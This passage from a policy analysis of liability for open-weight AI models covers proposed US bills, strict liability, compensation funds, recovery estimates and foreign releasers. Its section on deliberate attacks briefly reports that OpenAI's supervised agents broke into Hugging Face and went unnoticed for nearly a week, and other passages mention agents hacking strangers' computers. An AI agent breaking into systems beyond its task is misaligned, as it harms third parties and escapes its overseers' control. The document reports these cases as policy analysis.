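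Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer who substantially modifies an AI system would count as a developer. The software company would also count as one, as would a hospital that fine-tuned the model itself.

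Under an unusual rule in the bill, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the victim can make the deployer pay whatever the developer would have owed. If a Chinese company had released Ergo and no American court could reach it, the hospital could owe the patient damages for the company's mistake. The hospital could then seek the money from the developer, but it would face the same obstacle to collecting it. If Amazon were solvent and in court, however, the court would dismiss a hospital that had neither modified nor misused the agent.

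This rule would give hospitals a strong reason to ask who released a model before they buy a product built on it. But the bill does not limit liability to people who act in business. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or codes an AI system for use by others, so a student who posts a small model for free counts. The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after its enactment, even over earlier conduct. A company could improve or withdraw a closed model on the day the bill passed, but a releaser could not recall copies it published years earlier and would face claims over them.

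Other proposals focus on AI agents that harm third parties. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the same aim. A week earlier, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

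Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing a broader law, the SAFE AI Act, which they want to set a minimum standard that states can exceed (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service carried their announcement of a discussion draft on 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, although most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

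A rule about unintended actions suits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer while doing another task. For open-weight models, the rule must also specify whose intention counts. If a criminal strips Ergo's safeguards and tells it to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but Amazon does not.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

Someone who uses explosives to clear a site must pay for any damage to a neighbour's house, however careful the work was. American courts apply this rule to a few activities that remain seriously dangerous even with reasonable care. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that courts could apply it to advanced AI, which creates risks to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. A victim would have to prove that the activity was abnormally dangerous and that it caused the kind of harm that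 makes it abnormally dangerous.

Existing law may not impose strict liability on releasers. In 1990, a federal appeals court refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a rail tank car near Chicago in 1979 and cost about $1 million to clean up. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that the law treats activities, not substances, as abnormally dangerous, and that ordinary care could have prevented the leak. Amazon could similarly argue that Ergo is the substance and that the person who runs it carries out the activity.

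A statute could settle this. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published model legislation that legislators can copy and adapt. Its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), proposes strict liability for developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. The harm must include at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could count harm from a single event or add it up over any 12 months, which avoids the counting problem in SB 3444.

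For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any downstream use of the model or any model derived from it. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The families in the chemical attack would have to show that the attacker used Ergo or a descendant of it, that the model caused the deaths, and that such harm was foreseeable. SB 3444 would bar their claim against Amazon after a disaster of the same size unless they could prove intent or recklessness.

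The word "foreseeable" leaves the releaser some defence. Amazon might argue that nobody could have predicted what a particular group would do with a model that four other people had already altered. But developers know that people remove safeguards, and a court would probably ask whether this type of harm was foreseeable, not whether Amazon had foreseen each step. A releaser also could not avoid liability by skipping its tests, since the standard is what it reasonably could have foreseen.

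The five-year limit makes some sense because newer models will usually have overtaken an old one by then. But people can still use copies of the old model after the limit, and the families of those killed in an attack in the sixth year would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

The model bill exempts deployers, companies that build models into products, distributors, universities and end users from its strict liability. It also voids contracts that would make others cover the developer's costs. The exemption is meant to protect small companies that can't test or repair the original model, but some of them can do much of that work, as the people who retrained Whisper showed. If the software company's own fine-tuning caused a catastrophe, the company would therefore face only negligence and other existing claims, while Amazon could be strictly liable.

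### Insurance and compensation funds

Victims of a bankrupt or unknown releaser gain nothing from a claim against it, so some laws secure money for compensation in advance. American nuclear plant operators must carry $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute. This brings the total available to about $16 billion, which is also the legal cap on the industry's liability.

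Other schemes compensate injured people directly. Since 1988, a tax on vaccines has financed a US fund for people injured by them. The tax is now 75 cents for each disease a dose covers. Claimants don't have to prove fault. They also don't have to prove causation if an official table links the injury to the vaccine within a stated time. In exchange, the law protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. The public gives up legal claims, as it would if disclosure replaced liability, but injured people receive money.

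A European scheme for road accidents is a closer comparison for open-weight models. Every EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. An AI fund could similarly pay a patient without anyone having to identify which version of Ergo the agent used. The patient would have to prove an eligible injury and that an AI system caused it.

Legislators could finance the fund with a levy on companies that sell access to AI models. If these companies earn $20 billion a year, a levy of half a percent would raise $100 million a year, enough to compensate 50 patients who each lost $2 million. A single attack that killed 100 people, with damages of $10 million each, would use up ten years of levy income. The fund could limit each payment, or the government could cover the rest.

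Compulsory insurance would keep more pressure on the releaser to test, because an insurer can charge less to a company that tests well. But insurers need losses to be mostly independent, and a flaw in Ergo could appear in a thousand hospitals in the same week. The insurer also cannot see what people do with the weights, so it might refuse to cover derived models or set premiums for the worst case. A volunteer who had to buy such a policy before posting a model would probably not post it.

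| Rule | What must the victim prove? | What if someone else altered the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | The releaser may still pay if the change was foreseeable, but a later crime weakens the claim |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | A company that changed the model substantially can be liable, and the releaser too if the flaw was there at release |
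| Strict liability in the model bill | Foreseeable catastrophic harm that the model caused | The releaser pays for five years |
| Compensation fund | An eligible injury that an AI system caused | Payment does not depend on who made the change |

### From an injury to a payment

The disclosure formula multiplied the chances that a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Liability has to pass a similar test. For a given victim and defendant, the expected share of the loss that the victim recovers is:

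share recovered = M × S × F × C × P

- M is the chance that the victim identifies the model or product and who supplied it.
- S is the chance that the victim then sues.
- F is the chance of proving fault or a defect, whichever the rule requires.
- C is the chance of proving causation.
- P is the share of the damages that the victim actually collects, which depends on whether the defendant is solvent and within reach.

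As before, each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The values below are illustrative and apply to the overdose if Ergo already confused the units when Amazon released it. The model bill does not appear because one overdose is not a catastrophe. For the fund, S is the chance that the patient files a claim.

| Rule and defendant | M | S | F | C | P | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
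| Negligence, Amazon | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| Defective product with European presumptions, Amazon | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| Negligence, if a volunteer had released Ergo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Defective product with European presumptions, software company | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| Compensation fund | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

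M is below 1 for the releaser because the hospital may know only the name of the agent it bought. The software company is easier to identify but may not be able to pay in full. If a volunteer had released Ergo, the claim against the volunteer would be almost worthless, but the claim against the software company would be worth as much as before. This is the strongest practical argument for Europe's rule on companies that build free models into products.

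The values for S may be too high. Researchers who compared New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims estimated that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. A thousandfold overdose is easier to notice than most medical mistakes, but if S were 0.02, a negligence rule would make Amazon pay about half a percent of the patient's loss.

These shares also affect whether Amazon repairs the flaw. In the earlier example, the repair cost $200,000, and the flaw caused $500,000 of expected harm a year, or $1.5 million over the three years that copies might run uncorrected. Amazon saves money by repairing the flaw if victims can expect to recover more than $200,000 of that, a share of about 0.13. Under the negligence rule, Amazon expects to pay $180,000 and might leave the flaw alone. Under the European presumptions, it expects to pay about $336,000 and should fix it.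 Legal fees and bad publicity would give Amazon more reason to repair it. The fund returns the most money to patients, but Amazon would pay the same levy whether or not it fixed Ergo.

Liability and disclosure together can also address more of the harm than disclosure alone. Suppose Amazon's warning averts 31 percent of the harm, as in the medical scribe example, and victims recover 22 percent of the remaining losses from Amazon. About 46 percent of the harm is then either averted or compensated. If the warning gave Amazon immunity, that figure would fall to 31 percent, plus whatever victims could recover from others.

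A deliberate attack would depend mostly on M and C. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents, which it was supervising, had broken into Hugging Face. If a criminal runs a private copy of Ergo, investigators may never learn which model the criminal used unless they seize the computer. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault but doesn't help a family that cannot name a defendant. A person depicted in a fake sexual image faces the same obstacle, usually with less help from the police.

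### What open release would lose

Releasers may respond to liability by publishing fewer models. Open weights let a hospital keep patient records on its own computers, a Malaysian company retrain a speech model, and researchers examine a system without asking its maker. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good. This estimate indicates how useful open models are, but it doesn't measure how many releases liability would prevent.

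AI companies have publicly defended the benefits of open release. Masnick (2026) describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July against possible American limits on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it some days later, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia has a commercial interest in these models because it sells the chips on which many people run them. The letter concerned bans and restrictions, and a company that fears a ban might still accept liability for the harm it causes.

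The economic objection to liability, that it can deter worthwhile releases, is more serious. Suppose a volunteer's model would be worth $3 million a year to its users and cause $60,000 of expected harm. Society would clearly gain from its release, but the volunteer earns nothing and would not want to pay even a fraction of the $60,000. Strict liability is especially likely to prevent such a release because the releaser must pay for the harm without being paid for the benefits. Negligence avoids this in principle because a court can consider the benefits, but the judge then has to estimate them.

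Imposing liability only on commercial releases, as the European directive does, would protect volunteers. A company such as Mistral, which gives away weights and sells access to the same model, has revenue to pay damages or buy insurance. But the rule would also shield a company that set up a nonprofit to publish its weights, or a well-funded university that released something dangerous. A chemical attack is just as deadly if the releaser made no money, so legislators could exempt non-commercial releasers from claims over ordinary accidents but not over catastrophes.

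### Releasers who cannot pay

The threat of a $2 million judgment would frighten a volunteer with $5,000 in savings, but the judgment would compensate almost nobody. The threat may also fail to encourage enough care, because the volunteer has no financial reason to worry about damages beyond what they can pay.

A threshold on computing power would exempt most small releasers. Developers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) it trains on. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For the model with about 7.6 billion parameters, this gives roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the model bill's threshold.

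But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The image models used to make sexual pictures of people without their consent are also far below the threshold, so the model bill would not help the victims. Developers are learning to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will gradually exempt increasingly dangerous models. A legislature could update the threshold or require direct tests of models' abilities, though testing would cost small releasers more.

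A cap on damages makes liability easier to insure. With a cap of $10 million per disaster, a releaser can buy a policy for a known amount. But if 100 people die, each family receives $100,000, and the releaser has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the first $10 million. A cap works better alongside a fund that pays the damages above it, as long as someone finances the fund.

The most promising answer for small releasers is to make the company that sells the finished product liable. The software company can buy insurance and include the cost in its price. It might also prefer a model whose releaser publishes detailed test results, which would put some pressure on the releaser without a lawsuit. Hospitals would pay more for the agent, but the higher price would cover a risk that patients now bear. This answer fails when no company is selling a product, as when a teenager downloads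 an image model to make fake pictures of a classmate.

### Releasers abroad

Many popular open-weight models come from China, and an American or European victim may be unable to collect damages from a Chinese company with no local assets. American releasers can reasonably complain that strict rules would burden them while foreign competitors kept publishing. The public might end up with the same risks and fewer domestic models.

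The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States who can receive legal papers. A developer that refused could not deploy any AI system in the country. Having an agent to serve would make it easier to begin a lawsuit but would not guarantee that anyone would pay. An order against the developer also would not delete the copies of a model that Americans already had.

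Shifting liability to the deployer reduces the unfairness to American releasers. A hospital considering a Chinese model would have to account for the risk of paying for the developer's mistakes, which makes a product based on an American model such as Amazon's more attractive. But the hospital may know nothing about how the Chinese developer trained its model, and a small clinic could owe damages it cannot afford for a flaw it had no way to find.

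Liability for hosts could also cover foreign models. A cloud company that earns money by running a Chinese model for customers can test the model, watch for abuse and pay for harm it carelessly allowed. A site that only stores files has much less information. If Hugging Face were strictly liable for everything on its site, it would probably delete thousands of harmless models uploaded by people it did not know. A narrower rule would make it liable only if it ignored a credible report, but that would not help anyone harmed before such a report. Neither rule would cover files that people pass directly to one another.

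### Harm that would have happened anyway

Releasers argue that they should be liable only for marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. A criminal who uses Ergo, for example, might have committed the same crime with another open model, a search engine or a textbook. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing open models with existing tools and defences, and found that most of the misuse studies they examined had not made the full comparison.

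The objection is fair, but ordinary rules of proof can turn it into near immunity. Let *r₀* be the risk of an attack without the model and *r₁* the risk with it. If an attack happens, the probability that the model made the difference is:

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

Suppose the yearly risk was 1 percent before the release and 1.5 percent after it. The probability that the release caused the harm is then 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. In most civil cases, a victim must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. If the families have only these figures, they lose, because one third is less than one half. They would win only if the model had more than doubled the risk.

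Small increases in risk also compound. If five releasers each raise the risk by 20 percent, it grows to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5 times its original level. No releaser would have doubled the risk alone, so none would pay damages.

A legislature could instead make liability proportional, so that a releaser who added a third of the risk paid a third of the damages. That would give even small contributors a reason to take care. But nobody can measure the yearly risk of a chemical attack to within half a percentage point, and the parties' experts would give very different estimates. The families would also collect only part of their loss.

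The objection is much weaker for accidents. A hospital's old software might also have caused some wrong doses, but if it is clear from the logs that the agent changed micrograms to milligrams, the releaser cannot defend itself by pointing to other unreliable software. Fake sexual images are an intermediate case. People could make them by hand before AI models existed, but it took skill and time. A releaser whose model lets thousands of unskilled people make them easily can hardly claim to have added nothing, although each victim would still have to find out which model produced the picture.
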